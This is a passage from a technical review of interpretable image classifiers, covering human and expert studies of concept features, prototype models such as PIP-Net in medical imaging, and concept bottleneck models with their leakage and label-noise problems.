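Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which ticking the correct concepts would have led to the model's class, so the errors came from the participants and not from the explanations. People spent more time on longer lists and missed more concepts, but their guesses were not noticeably worse. Concepts were barely more useful than example photographs.

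Participants then chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, after seeing how often each matched the model's predictions. The most popular choice was 16 concepts, which 33% of participants picked, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts. This guideline is reasonable, but it is not a measured limit of human ability, since recognition declined gradually and 21% of participants preferred 32.

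These numbers are totals for the whole list of concepts, not for each class. In QPM, comparing the two cowbirds takes six features, because they share four and each has one of its own. Comparing four unrelated species could take as many as 20. The limit of five features per class therefore keeps the list short only if the classes are similar.

The recognition rates suggest that naming all the features may not be enough. The concepts in this experiment already had ordinary names, yet people missed 28% of those present even when the list had only eight concepts. If a person recognises each of a bird's five features 72% of the time, independently of the others, they will recognise all five in only 19% of photographs.

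### Comparing features with a field guide

Crowdworkers generally don't know which details separate similar birds, so *Less Is More* (Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues, 2024) used an identification guide from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology instead of participants. The researchers took two to four distinguishing marks from the guide for each of five species, such as the Cedar Waxwing's yellow belly, and outlined these marks by hand in 300 photographs from the bird dataset.

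Kondapaneni and colleagues then compared the outlines with heatmaps from an ordinary network. An existing method produces one heatmap per unit, which can be about 8,000 per photograph. They compressed these into ten mixtures. For each mark, they took the best-fitting heatmap and divided the area it shared with the outline by the total area the two covered. The ten mixtures scored second only to a set of 300 separate heatmaps. The heatmaps of the ten most important units did much worse, because many of them highlighted the same part of the bird.

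A few heatmaps can thus cover most of what many show, but they may not divide the bird up as the guide does. The guide's white wing stripes on the Bohemian Waxwing appeared as two patterns, one for each stripe, while the orange bill and striped crown of the White-crowned Sparrow appeared as one. Such mismatches lower the score even when the heatmap is accurate. A heatmap that covers exactly one of two equally large stripes scores 0.5. A heatmap that covers exactly the bill and the crown scores 0.2 for the bill if the bill makes up a fifth of that area.

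Kondapaneni and colleagues also grouped similar heatmaps across the photographs of each species. Only one or two groups per species matched the outlined marks well, so the researchers searched the guide for descriptions that fit the other groups. For one White-throated Sparrow group, they found a description of the white wing bars, which they had not outlined. For a Cedar Waxwing group, they found a sentence about the birds perching at the tips of thin branches, but those heatmaps may well be highlighting the branches and not the bird. Someone who looks for a matching description after seeing the heatmaps will often find one, so such a match needs a test on new photographs.

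The study has limited relevance to sparse classifiers because it compares locations and its heatmaps combine many units. QPM would need a single feature for each mark.

### Q-SENN, QPM and CHiQPM

The Hannover group has not reported an experiment with people on any of these three models. Norrenbrock and colleagues used computed metrics to estimate how well Q-SENN's features match human concepts. The QPM paper does not list an experiment with people among its contributions. The CHiQPM paper, published in late 2025, states that it involved no research with human subjects and leaves studies of its explanations to future work.

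All three papers reasonably cite HIVE as evidence against prototypes, but the group's own features have not been tested in the same way. In the CHiQPM paper, Norrenbrock and colleagues argue that their features are more predictable than prototypes. For example, they expect a user who has seen the red-eye feature to predict a low activation for a Bronzed Cowbird with a pale eye.

Testing this would be fairly inexpensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with their method would cost about $25,000. At the same rate, testing the 50 features of a QPM would cost about $180. Kim and colleagues paid $70 for one of their studies with 50 participants, and they consider the time and skill needed to design a study, rather than the money, the main difficulty.

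The choice of photographs would matter most. If each pair showed a Bronzed Cowbird and a gull, workers could succeed by recognising the species. A fair test would therefore also need pairs of Bronzed Cowbirds in which only one bird has a visible red eye, and pairs from the other species that the classifier identifies using the feature.

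## Experts inspecting, naming and correcting features

A lay person can often see that several images share something without knowing the word for it. An expert is more likely to know the word, and can also judge whether the feature is a sensible basis for a decision. For example, a radiologist would object to a model that diagnoses a fracture from the text marker in the corner of an X-ray. Most published work of this kind is in medicine. Among the Hannover group's own models, the main example is the "four engines" feature of the aircraft classifier, which the researchers named themselves.

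### The aircraft feature, step by step

Norrenbrock and colleagues first plotted the feature's activation over the training photographs. The activations fell into a high group and a low group, which suggested that the feature corresponds to a property an aircraft either has or lacks.

Next, they looked at photographs from different parts of this range, each with a heatmap. They made each heatmap by blurring one square of the photograph at a time and recording how far the feature's activation fell. If blurring the engines lowers the activation from 0.8 to 0.3, that square gets a value of 0.5. If blurring the tail raises it to 0.9, the square gets 0, because blurring should not add anything the feature responds to. They repeated this with squares of five sizes, from 28 to 224 pixels wide, and combined the results, since the relevant part may be small or large.

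They named the feature "four engines" based on the photographs and heatmaps, then tested the name on the Airbus A340-500 and the BAe 146-300. The four engines are not clearly visible in the three photographs of these types with the lowest activations, as expected if the name is correct.

This supports the name only weakly. The dataset has about 67 training photographs per type, so these are three out of roughly 130. If a wrong name had an even chance of fitting each photograph, it would fit all three one time in eight. A photograph taken from an awkward angle that hides the engines is also likely to hide other parts. To rule those parts out, someone would have to check how often the engines are hidden in photographs with high activations, and whether other features are also less active in the three photographs with low activations.

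The rival name "propeller" cannot explain the high activations for these two jets on its own, but the feature might respond to either property. The three readings predict these activations:

| Aircraft | "Four engines" | "Propeller" | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus A340-500 (four jet engines) | high | low | high |
| C-130 Hercules (four propellers) | high | high | high |
| ATR 72 (two propellers) | low | high | high |
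| Boeing 737 (two jet engines) | low | low | low |

Only the ATR 72 can distinguish the reading "four engines" from the reading "either one". Both types in the test belong in the first row, where both readings give the same prediction, so more photographs of them would not have shown which reading is right.

### From a guess to an accepted name

To name a feature, Norrenbrock and colleagues recommend looking at where it responds, at extreme examples, at synthetic images that activate it strongly, and at which classes use it. The list of classes is especially helpful in a sparse model. With 100 aircraft types, an average of ten types use each feature, and an aviation expert can look for what those types have in common. They may well share several traits, so the expert gets candidate names rather than a definite one.

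The aircraft example suggests a general procedure:

1. Propose a name and at least one rival, using photographs from the whole range of activations and not just the highest.
2. Choose new photographs for which the name and the rival predict different activations, before looking at the activations themselves.
3. Test in both directions. The feature should be high when the concept is visible and low when it is not. The aircraft check covered only four-engined types, so it could not reveal a high activation on a twin-engined one.
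4. Accept, narrow, split or reject the name.

Narrowing a name means limiting it to the classes for which it holds, so "red eye" would become "red eye, among cowbirds and similar species". Splitting means giving the feature different names for different classes, such as "four engines" for the A340 and "propeller" for the ATR 72. An expert can do this without changing the network, because each class has its own weight for the feature. The explanations then read correctly, but the feature remains polysemantic, and a propeller still adds to the A340's score. An expert should reject a name if the feature is a class detector or if no description predicts its activation.

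If a feature's name has to hold for every class that uses the feature, experts must check it in each of those classes. With five features per class, that means 500 checks for the aircraft types, 1,000 for the bird species and 5,000 for ImageNet. The work grows with the number of classes even if the pool stays at 50 features. Some users need fewer checks. For example, "four engines" is good enough for someone who only wants to know how the model tells an A340 from a twin-engined airliner.

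### PIP-Net's prototypes and scoring sheet

Several medical studies in which experts reviewed or corrected features build on PIP-Net, a prototype model that also adds up weighted features. In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues use a toy task to illustrate the problem they wanted to solve. Children in a set of drawings are happy if the picture contains the sun or a dog. A network trained only on the labels "happy" and "sad" could classify every drawing correctly while using one feature for both the sun and the dog. That feature would be polysemantic, and a person who saw mostly dogs among its examples would misname it.

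PIP-Net divides an image into a grid of patches and, for each patch, distributes a total of 1 among all its prototypes. A patch might be 0.9 prototype A and 0.1 prototype B. Each feature is a prototype's presence score, which is the highest share it gets from any patch in the image. One clearly visible eye is therefore enough to give an eye prototype a score near 1, whereas the Hannover models average over the whole image.

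The first stage of training uses no class labels. Nauta and colleagues make two altered copies of every image, with changes that a person would consider unimportant, and train the network to assign the same patch to the same prototype in both. The loss for a patch is

−log(*z*′ · *z*″)

where *z*′ and *z*″ are the patch's shares in the two copies. The dot means that the shares for each prototype are multiplied and the products added up. With shares of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), the sum is 0.74 and the loss is 0.30. If the second copy's shares were (0.1, 0.9), the loss would be 1.71. If both copies had (0.5, 0.5), it would be 0.69, so the network is also penalised for being undecided. A second loss term requires every prototype to appear at least once in each batch of images, which stops the network from assigning all patches to a single prototype.

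In the second stage, the network also learns the classes. Weights cannot be negative, and the training formula makes large weights less rewarding, so most weights shrink to zero. The result resembles a scoring sheet in which each prototype found in the image adds points to one or more classes. If an image contains none of the relevant prototypes, all classes score close to zero and the user can treat the image as unfamiliar. When Nauta and colleagues set a threshold at which a model for cats and dogs accepted 95% of pet photographs, the model also accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs.

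PIP-Net learns how many prototypes to keep. Its best version kept 495 for the 200 bird species, with an accuracy of 84.3%, and 172 for 37 breeds of cats and dogs. A typical bird prediction uses only four prototypes for the predicted species, but naming every bird prototype would mean going through almost ten times as many features as in QPM.

Nauta and colleagues tested whether each PIP-Net prototype has a consistent meaning by taking the ten patches that activate it most and checking how often they contained the same annotated body part. This purity was 93% for the best version of PIP-Net on test images and 65% with ResNet-50 as the feature extractor, compared with 46% for the older ProtoPNet. But purity depends only on the body part. A prototype for "anything bright blue" would score badly although it is easy to name, and one that responds only to the head of a single species would score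 100%. The QPM paper found some such class detectors in PIP-Net.

### Two radiologists and 35 prototypes

A medical diagnosis often involves only two classes, so a model can use far fewer prototypes. In *PIPNet3D*, De Santi, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024) adapted PIP-Net to three-dimensional brain scans from 243 people with Alzheimer's disease and 307 without cognitive impairment. They trained five models on different splits of these scans. Each started with 512 possible prototypes, and the five models ended with 10, 11, 5, 5 and 4.

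Two radiologists at the University Hospital of Marburg rated all 35 remaining prototypes on three statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). For each prototype, they saw the training scan that activated it most, with a box around the relevant region, and a close-up of that region. De Santi and colleagues counted a prototype as coherent on a statement if the two ratings averaged at least 3.5.

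| Statement | All prototypes | Prototypes for "healthy" | Prototypes for "Alzheimer's" | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The region is one that Alzheimer's typically affects | 70% | 54% | 87% | 0.80 |
| The region looks abnormal for "Alzheimer's" and normal for "healthy" | 90% | 93% | 77% | 0.76 |
| The model's prediction from this region is correct | 90% | 93% | 87% | 0.85 |

The percentages are averages over the five models and correspond to about 25, 31 and 32 of the 35 prototypes. The intraclass correlation measures agreement and is 1 if the raters always give the same score, so the two radiologists agreed well.

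The "healthy" prototypes did worst on location. De Santi and colleagues suggest that this is because PIP-Net has to find positive evidence for every class, including one defined by the absence of disease. In one of these prototypes, both radiologists saw enlarged ventricles, a sign of Alzheimer's, so the model was apparently using a symptom as evidence of health. In two "Alzheimer's" prototypes, the region showed little or no sign of disease. The ratings cannot show whether the model is wrong there or has detected something that people cannot see.

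The 93% for the appearance of "healthy" prototypes is less impressive than it looks, because almost any region of a healthy brain looks normal and a randomly placed box would often pass too. The study did not include random boxes for comparison, but if 85% of them passed, a set of 18 would have more than a one in five chance of doing at least as well as the models' 17 out of 18.

The radiologists also saw only one scan per prototype, so they could not tell whether it responds to the same thing in other patients. De Santi and colleagues checked this by computer and found that most prototypes stayed in almost the same place from scan to scan. But the boxes were large, and each covered several brain regions. Their average entropy, which measures how mixed a box's contents are, was 3.1, where 0 would mean a single region. If the unit is bits, this is as mixed as a box divided equally among eight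 or nine regions. So even when a prototype's location is stable, it may be unclear which structure in the box matters.

They then removed the prototypes whose appearance did not fit their class, about four of the 35. Balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, stayed at 82%. The share of Alzheimer's patients the models recognised fell from 76% to 74%, which was not statistically significant. With only five models and large differences between them, the experiment could have missed a moderate loss. Still, the expert review was useful in practice, because it made the models simpler and the removed prototypes could no longer influence a diagnosis.

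Retraining a classifier can change how many prototypes it keeps. The five models had the same design and were trained on scans from the same collection, but they kept between 4 and 11 prototypes, and the radiologists had to rate each set separately. The more accurate models tended to use more prototypes per scan (correlation 0.91, from only five models). If this pattern holds, experts will have more to review as models improve.

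### Retinal scans and mammograms

Annotations can replace part of an expert's review if specialists have already marked the relevant structures. *PiPViT* (Oghbaie, Araújo and Bogunović, 2025) does this for cross-sectional scans of the retina. It replaces PIP-Net's feature extractor with a vision transformer, a network that relates distant patches of an image to each other. The researchers trained the model to distinguish normal retinas from ones with drusen, which are yellow deposits under the retina. They then compared the main drusen prototype with 1,132 drusen that annotators had outlined in 105 scans.

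The measure was average precision, which is higher when a prototype finds many drusen without highlighting healthy tissue. The new model scored 0.227 out of 1, PIP-Net 0.023 and ProtoPNet 0.272. All the models classified the scans almost perfectly, so their accuracy could not be used to judge how well their prototypes matched the drusen. PIP-Net's highlighted spots were too small to cover whole deposits, which lowers average precision, so its very low score does not mean that its prototype detects something else. A doctor might still recognise the spots as drusen, although they would be a poor guide to how far the disease has spread.

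ProtoPNet scored highest, but Oghbaie and colleagues prefer their own model because ProtoPNet's heatmaps were coarse and its prototypes repeated each other. Adding a second prototype raised their model's score to 0.25 but barely changed ProtoPNet's, which supports their claim that ProtoPNet's prototypes repeat each other.

For other eye diseases, Oghbaie and colleagues looked at example scans to match prototypes to signs such as a swollen retina or fluid between its layers. These matches are plausible, but the paper reports no ratings by independent ophthalmologists. Oghbaie's team also acknowledges that the model sometimes gives too much weight to less relevant areas, such as the gel that fills the eye.

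In Carloni's doctoral thesis, *Human-Aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a radiologist reviewed ProtoPNet's prototypes for breast masses in mammograms. The radiologist assessed how good the prototypes were, whether they responded to the right areas, and whether the overall explanations were relevant. Carloni concludes that the explanations align with a radiologist's viewpoint. However, one person's view cannot show how far radiologists would agree with each other, so the two independent ratings in the Alzheimer's study are more informative.

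### Switching features off

An expert who finds a bad feature can remove it from a scoring sheet by setting its weights to zero. Suppose a skin classifier has learned that coloured stickers beside a mole indicate a benign one, because they appear mostly in photographs of benign moles. In this invented example, a photograph shows a sticker next to a suspicious mole:

| Prototype | Presence | Weight | Points |
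|---|---|---|---|
| coloured sticker | 0.9 | 3.0 for benign | 2.7 |
| even colour | 0.5 | 2.0 for benign | 1.0 |
| irregular border | 0.8 | 2.5 for malignant | 2.0 |

The model scores "benign" at 3.7 and "malignant" at 2.0, so it classifies the image as benign. Removing the sticker prototype lowers the benign score to 1.0, which changes the classification to malignant. This correction requires no retraining, and its effect on every score is known exactly.

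*Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of prototype models in medical imaging, describes a 2023 study in which Meike Nauta's team used PIP-Net in this way on X-rays of bones and joints and on close-up images of skin. The team added artefacts to images and switched prototypes off to see how the predictions changed. This is a stronger test than asking whether a prototype looks suspicious, because it shows whether the prototype affects the prediction.

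Removing a feature works well only if it has a single meaning and no other feature can replace it. If a polysemantic feature responds to stickers in some images and to a real symptom in others, removing it also removes information about the symptom. If another feature also responds to stickers, the classifier can still use them as a shortcut.

Removing a feature is also riskier in the Hannover models than in PIP-Net because each class uses so few features. In a 50-feature bird model, removing one leaves about 20 species with only four features each. Suppose the two cowbirds share four features in a CHiQPM, and an expert removes the red-eye feature because it responds to the wrong things on gulls. The Bronzed Cowbird then has only the four features it shares with the Shiny Cowbird. Since CHiQPM's features cannot be negative, the Bronzed Cowbird can never score higher than the Shiny Cowbird.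 Restricting the feature's name to similar species is safer in this case, because after a removal the developers would have to assign a replacement feature and fine-tune the model again, which can change the meaning of the other 49.

Instead of removing a feature, a doctor can correct some models by drawing a box on an X-ray and naming the finding inside it. Khanbayov, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *GRAPE*, point out that such a system will follow a wrong correction as readily as a right one. Their model therefore checks the doctor's label against its own similarity scores. For each finding, it averages the image's similarity to that finding's prototypes over the area of the box. If another finding scores more than 0.05 higher than the one the doctor named, the model displays a warning. For example, if the doctor writes "cavity" and the averages are 0.30 for a cavity and 0.42 for fluid,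 the difference of 0.12 triggers a warning.

At a favourable setting, the check caught 85% of wrong labels. But Khanbayov and colleagues simulated these errors by computer and did not test the system with doctors. They also report that the check catches far fewer errors when set to produce as few false alarms as a clinic would tolerate. The model's evidence is not very reliable either. On X-rays of tuberculosis patients, its strongest response to a finding fell inside the marked area in 11.7% of cases. So when the doctor and the model disagree, there is little reason to assume that the doctor is wrong.

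Experts can use a prototype's name as training material too. Le and colleagues describe a method called Proto2Seg, in which a pathologist assigns groups of similar tissue patches to tissue types. The program uses these assignments to label regions in the training images. A wrong name then does more damage than in an explanation, since the next model learns from it. (Some methods avoid naming learned features altogether by collecting the labels before training.)

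### Selected examples and missing comparisons

Expert reviews are rare even in medicine. Le and colleagues chose 101 of 486 studies to analyse in detail and found 26 that explain predictions through image parts or similar cases. Only four of these test whether the explanation reflects what the model uses, and only two test it with people. The real number of expert reviews is somewhat higher, because the 101 leave out many studies that apply an existing design to a new organ. For example, the Alzheimer's study is not one of the two.

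Most of the other studies show a few hand-picked images, compare heatmaps with areas that experts have marked, or report computed scores. Hand-picked images can make a model look better than it is. In a caption in the GRAPE paper, for example, Khanbayov and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the three X-rays to make their model's advantage as large as possible and that the images are not representative. Many papers don't explain how they chose their examples, so the remaining features may not look as good.

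A plausible name is also easy to find after seeing the highlighted regions, as with the field guide to birds. Experts can find one even more easily, because they know many signs of a disease and so have more names to choose from.

The most common weakness is the lack of a comparison group. One of the two studies with people had only two participants, a medical student and a person without medical training, which is too few for any conclusion about doctors. In the other, much better study, Nicolson and colleagues asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and finally with the prediction and an explanation based on prototypes. The predictions cut the average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. The explanations did not reduce it significantly further, although they made the clinicians more confident, and some clinicians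 did worse with them.

Without the middle step, the study would have seemed to show that explanations help. Similarly, experts' approval of a model's features in a review, even if justified, does not mean that seeing those features helps anyone notice a wrong prediction.

### Has anyone named all the features?

None of the Hannover group's papers on the SLDD-Model, Q-SENN, QPM or CHiQPM reports that an expert labelled every feature of a model. In the SLDD paper, Norrenbrock and colleagues named only the aircraft feature by hand. The red-eye feature of the later models is also a single example.

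The Alzheimer's study comes closest to a complete review, since the two radiologists rated every prototype that the five models kept. They judged whether each prototype fitted its diagnosis, but did not have to agree on a name for it. Each model had at most 11 prototypes and only two classes. A bird model with 50 features and 200 species would require far more checks, and experts would have to distinguish properties that often occur together.

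A full labelling of one such model would be valuable even if many features turned out to have no name. Two experts would need to name all 50 features independently and test each other's names on new photographs. The published result should list every feature, including those the experts split or rejected, so readers can see how many of the 200 species have a reliable explanation.

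## Training on concept labels supplied by experts

Researchers can also choose the concepts before training. Experts list the concepts and mark them in the training images, and the network learns one feature for each. Researchers then know what each feature is meant to represent, such as "red eye", although it may still respond to something else.

### Three ways to train a bottleneck

*Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, describes the standard design. The first part of the model predicts every concept on the list from the image, and the second part predicts the class from those concept predictions. The predictions are the bottleneck, since the second part receives no other information about the image.

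Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

- In independent training, the first part learns to predict concepts from images, and the second learns to predict classes from the human concept labels.
- In sequential training, the first part learns in the same way, but the second learns from the first part's predictions, including its mistakes.
- In joint training, both parts learn together and minimise

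class error + λ × (sum of the concept errors)

Raising λ gives accurate concepts more weight relative to accurate classes. At λ = 0, nothing ties the features to the concepts. Koh and colleagues chose 0.01 for birds and 1 for knee X-rays, which gave the most accurate class predictions of the values that kept concept accuracy high.

Unlike the Hannover models, these are not sparse. The bird model has 112 concepts, and each species' score uses all of them.

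### Birds and knee X-rays

The 36,369 X-rays come from 4,172 patients in the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which follows people who have knee arthritis or are at risk of it. The model predicts a severity grade from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, which radiologists also use to decide the grade.

| Model | Species accuracy | Bird concept accuracy | Error in X-ray grade |
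|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 96.6% | 0.44 |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 96.6% | 0.42 |
| Joint | 80.1% | 96.9% | 0.42 |
| Ordinary network | 82.5% | 90.7% | 0.44 |

The last column is the root mean square error, in grades. The ordinary network has no concept features, so Koh and colleagues trained a linear predictor for each concept on the network's internal activations.

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on X-rays, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the images to match the ordinary network. On birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by between two and seven points.

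A model that always answered "absent" would have a concept accuracy of about 90%, because the average bird concept is absent from about nine photographs in ten. An accuracy of 97% is therefore less impressive than it looks. The F1 score, which doesn't count correct "absent" answers, is 0.92 for the bottleneck models and 0.77 for the ordinary network, so training on labels produces better detectors of the listed concepts than searching a finished network for them.

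The X-ray labels involve less expert judgement than they seem to. Two radiologists graded each knee, with a third for some disagreements, but a single radiologist assessed most of the other concepts. Radiologists assessed the concepts other than joint-space narrowing only in people who had arthritis in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues entered zero for everyone else, which means that many labels come from a person's diagnosis rather than an examination of that X-ray. This probably makes the concepts look more informative about the grade than they are.

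They also dropped eight of the 18 available concepts, including cysts, because at most 5% of the training images showed them and the model could not learn them accurately.

Concept labels may help classifiers handle misleading backgrounds. On TravelingBirds, the bottleneck models reached 50% to 52% accuracy, compared with 37% for the ordinary network. But Norrenbrock and colleagues got only 36.9% from a concept bottleneck model on that dataset, so the benefit seems to depend on the set-up.

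### Correcting a concept

If the model mistakes an artefact for a bone spur, a radiologist can set "bone spur" to absent, and the second part recalculates the grade without retraining. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's concept predictions with the true labels. Correcting two concepts cut the error on X-rays from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. On birds, they corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and accuracy rose noticeably only after they had corrected several groups.

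The independent models did best after correction. Their second part had been trained on human labels, and a correction supplies the same kind of input. Correction did not help the joint bird model, and in a joint X-ray model with λ = 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the grading slightly less accurate. The X-ray model's concept scores must have carried information that the true values lack.

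The bird simulation also makes correction easier than it would be in practice. Every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, so replacing the model's predictions with those labels nearly identifies the species. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, reached 99.8% accuracy by correcting every concept. A real user sees only the photograph, so they can't correct the colour of a belly that is hidden.

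### A wing score that also carries the species

Suppose two species both have black wings, and a jointly trained model has to tell them apart using only the concept "black wing". This should be impossible. But the model can give the wing a slightly higher score whenever it recognises the Bronzed Cowbird. In this invented example, the second part calculates 20 × wing score − 18 and answers "Bronzed" if the result is positive:

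| Photograph | "Black wing" score | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bronzed Cowbird | 0.95 | 1 | Bronzed |
| Shiny Cowbird | 0.85 | −1 | Shiny |
| Shiny Cowbird, after a user sets the wing to 1 | 1.00 | 2 | Bronzed |

Both scores correctly indicate a black wing, so concept accuracy is 100%. The difference between the scores encodes the species. In the last row, the user's correction is accurate, but it changes a correct species prediction to an incorrect one.

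Joint training rewards this gap between the two species' wing scores. Under the standard logarithmic loss, a model that can only guess between the species has a class error of 0.69, and using the gap reduces it to 0.31. Lowering the Shiny Cowbird's wing score from 0.95 to 0.85 raises the concept error by 0.11, but with a weight of λ = 0.01 this adds only 0.001 to the total loss.

Researchers call this concept leakage: a concept's score carries information that the concept itself does not contain.

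### Tests for leakage

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested this by training knee models with only one concept each. The joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on the concept, which is only slightly worse than the 0.42 with all ten concepts. Predictors that used the radiologists' own value for the same concept had errors between 0.59 and 0.80. A joint model's "bone spur" score therefore predicts the grade much better than the radiologists' bone spur value does.

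The sequential and independent models came much closer to those predictors, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only safe choice.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that sequential training can leak too. They trained a model on the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", using a dataset of handwritten digits that contained no fours or fives. The correct labels were therefore the same for every image and could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones. But a second network that received only the model's two concept scores did so with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The score for "is a 4" depends on how much a digit resembles a 4, so it contains some information about the shape of every digit.

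Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues designed a task in which the answer was yes if at least two of three concepts were present, then supplied labels for only two. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the true values of those two concepts allow a score of at most 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so it must have passed on information about the third concept through the other two.

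An obvious remedy is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept. In the cowbird example, 0.95 and 0.85 would both become "yes", and the difference would disappear. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared such "hard" models with the usual "soft" ones on birds:

| Model | All 112 concepts correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
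| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, concepts predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The model in the last row bases each prediction partly on its earlier ones, so it can learn that some concepts, such as fur and scales, exclude each other.

With λ = 0.01, the joint model got every concept right for only one photograph in a thousand but still named most species correctly. Most of its concept predictions may still have been right. If 3% of all concept predictions are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, only about 3% of photographs will have every concept right. Correcting the concepts gives clearer evidence of leakage. As Havasi and colleagues corrected more concepts, the soft sequential and joint models got worse, while the hard models improved.

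The 81.4% in the last row also needs a caveat, because the labels are the same for a whole species. A network that recognises the species can get the whole list right without looking at each part, which would explain why the two percentages in that row are almost equal. Hard concepts block leakage through small differences in score, but they don't force the "leg colour" feature to respond to legs.

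Heatmaps suggest that models trained on concept labels often predict a concept without using the part of the image it describes. In the examples from Margeloiu and colleagues, the heatmap for wing pattern covered the whole bird and the one for leg colour missed the leg, even with independent training. They concede that heatmap methods may not suit these models. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) applied a different method to a photograph of a Le Conte's Sparrow and similarly concluded that the models can predict a concept about a part, such as the bill, without seeing it.

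*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that some newer designs improve accuracy by giving each concept a list of numbers instead of one score, but that this leaves more room for leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) supports this with a leakage score, which measures how much more a predicted concept reveals about the class than the concept's true value does. In a single run, a plain bottleneck model scored 0.052 and one with lists of numbers scored 0.098. Another design scored 0.002 because it predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts, so a low leakage score is meaningful only if the model uses its concepts.

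### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. If a list for classifying animals lacks "scales", for example, a model without leakage may be unable to recognise reptiles, and few people would use it. On this view, some leakage is harmless if the model also learns to answer well after a user has corrected every concept.

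Critics object that nobody can reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning from its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the list of concepts is incomplete, the concepts can't fully explain even a model that doesn't leak.

This is a good argument about accuracy and correction, but a weaker one about whether a feature matches its name. If a model without leakage lacks the concept "scales", it will confuse some animals, and an expert can see from the errors that the concept list is too short. A leaky model gives the right answer even though the concepts it displays don't account for that answer, so the missing concept is harder to notice.

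### What wrong labels do

Park and colleagues tested how much damage wrong labels do by flipping concept labels in the bird dataset at random before training:

| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy after correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

Labelling errors do so much damage partly because most concepts are rare, and for a rare concept even a low error rate can produce more false "present" labels than correct ones.

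Label errors also harm some concepts more than others. With 20% of labels flipped, average accuracy fell to 66% for about a quarter of the concepts and stayed at 99% for the rest. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the species' score were all in the less accurate group. An average accuracy of 92% across all concepts can therefore hide failures in the concepts that an explanation would list first.

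The vulnerable concepts tend to be those the model is unsure about, so a user can find some of them. With 20% of labels flipped, correcting the five most uncertain concepts in each photograph raised species accuracy to 71.2%, compared with 56.2% for correcting five at random. Park and colleagues also used a training method that favours solutions in which small changes to the weights barely raise the error, which added about four points at the same noise level. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) ran similar tests with 10% to 40% of labels flipped and found that a loss based on preferences generally performed better than the usual one.

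But randomly flipping labels is a poor model of human error. People make the same mistakes repeatedly, and a network can learn a repeated mistake as part of the concept.

### Redness on dark skin

*SkinCon* (2023) is a set of 3,230 photographs of skin diseases in which dermatologists marked the presence of 48 clinical concepts. Two dermatologists chose the concepts from the terms doctors use to describe skin lesions. Only 22 of the 48 appear in at least 50 images, so more than half of the concepts have too few examples, even though experts chose them for this purpose.

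Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026), in *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, compared the labels for light and dark skin within the same disease. The odds that annotators marked redness in a photograph were 0.17 times as high for dark skin as for light skin. At that ratio, if they marked redness in half of the photographs of a disease on light skin, they would mark it in about 15% of those on dark skin. They marked darkened and lightened patches more often on dark skin, with odds ratios of 6.2 and 4.5. Labels for raised spots and scaling, which don't depend on colour, showed no clear difference.

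A concept model trained on these labels learned the same pattern. Its ratio for redness on new photographs was 0.25, although it was not given the skin type. Its concept accuracy would look fine, because the test labels have the same pattern.

Three automatic methods for finding wrong labels did not help much. Li and colleagues tested them on photographs without a redness label, some of which had a dermatologist-checked caption that mentioned redness. The methods scored between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing, while a rule based only on how common redness is in each disease scored 0.72. The methods rely on a model trained on the same labels, so they may miss any error that the model has learned.

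Not all the differences are necessarily errors. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, so annotators probably missed some of it, but changes in pigment may be more common there. The captions could not show which differences were errors, because only 109 photographs were suitable for the comparison and the dermatologists who checked the captions had seen the same images. A doctor correcting the model from a photograph might also miss the redness. Li and colleagues had only 242 photographs of dark skin after removing near-duplicates, but the ratios were in the same direction when they used a second set of skin-type labels.

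### Labels from a vision-language model

Labelling is expensive, so some researchers automate it. In methods such as Label-free CBM, a language model suggests concepts for each class, and CLIP's scores for these concepts replace the human labels. SALF-CBM, a later method, scores regions of the image separately, so it also produces a map of where each concept applies.

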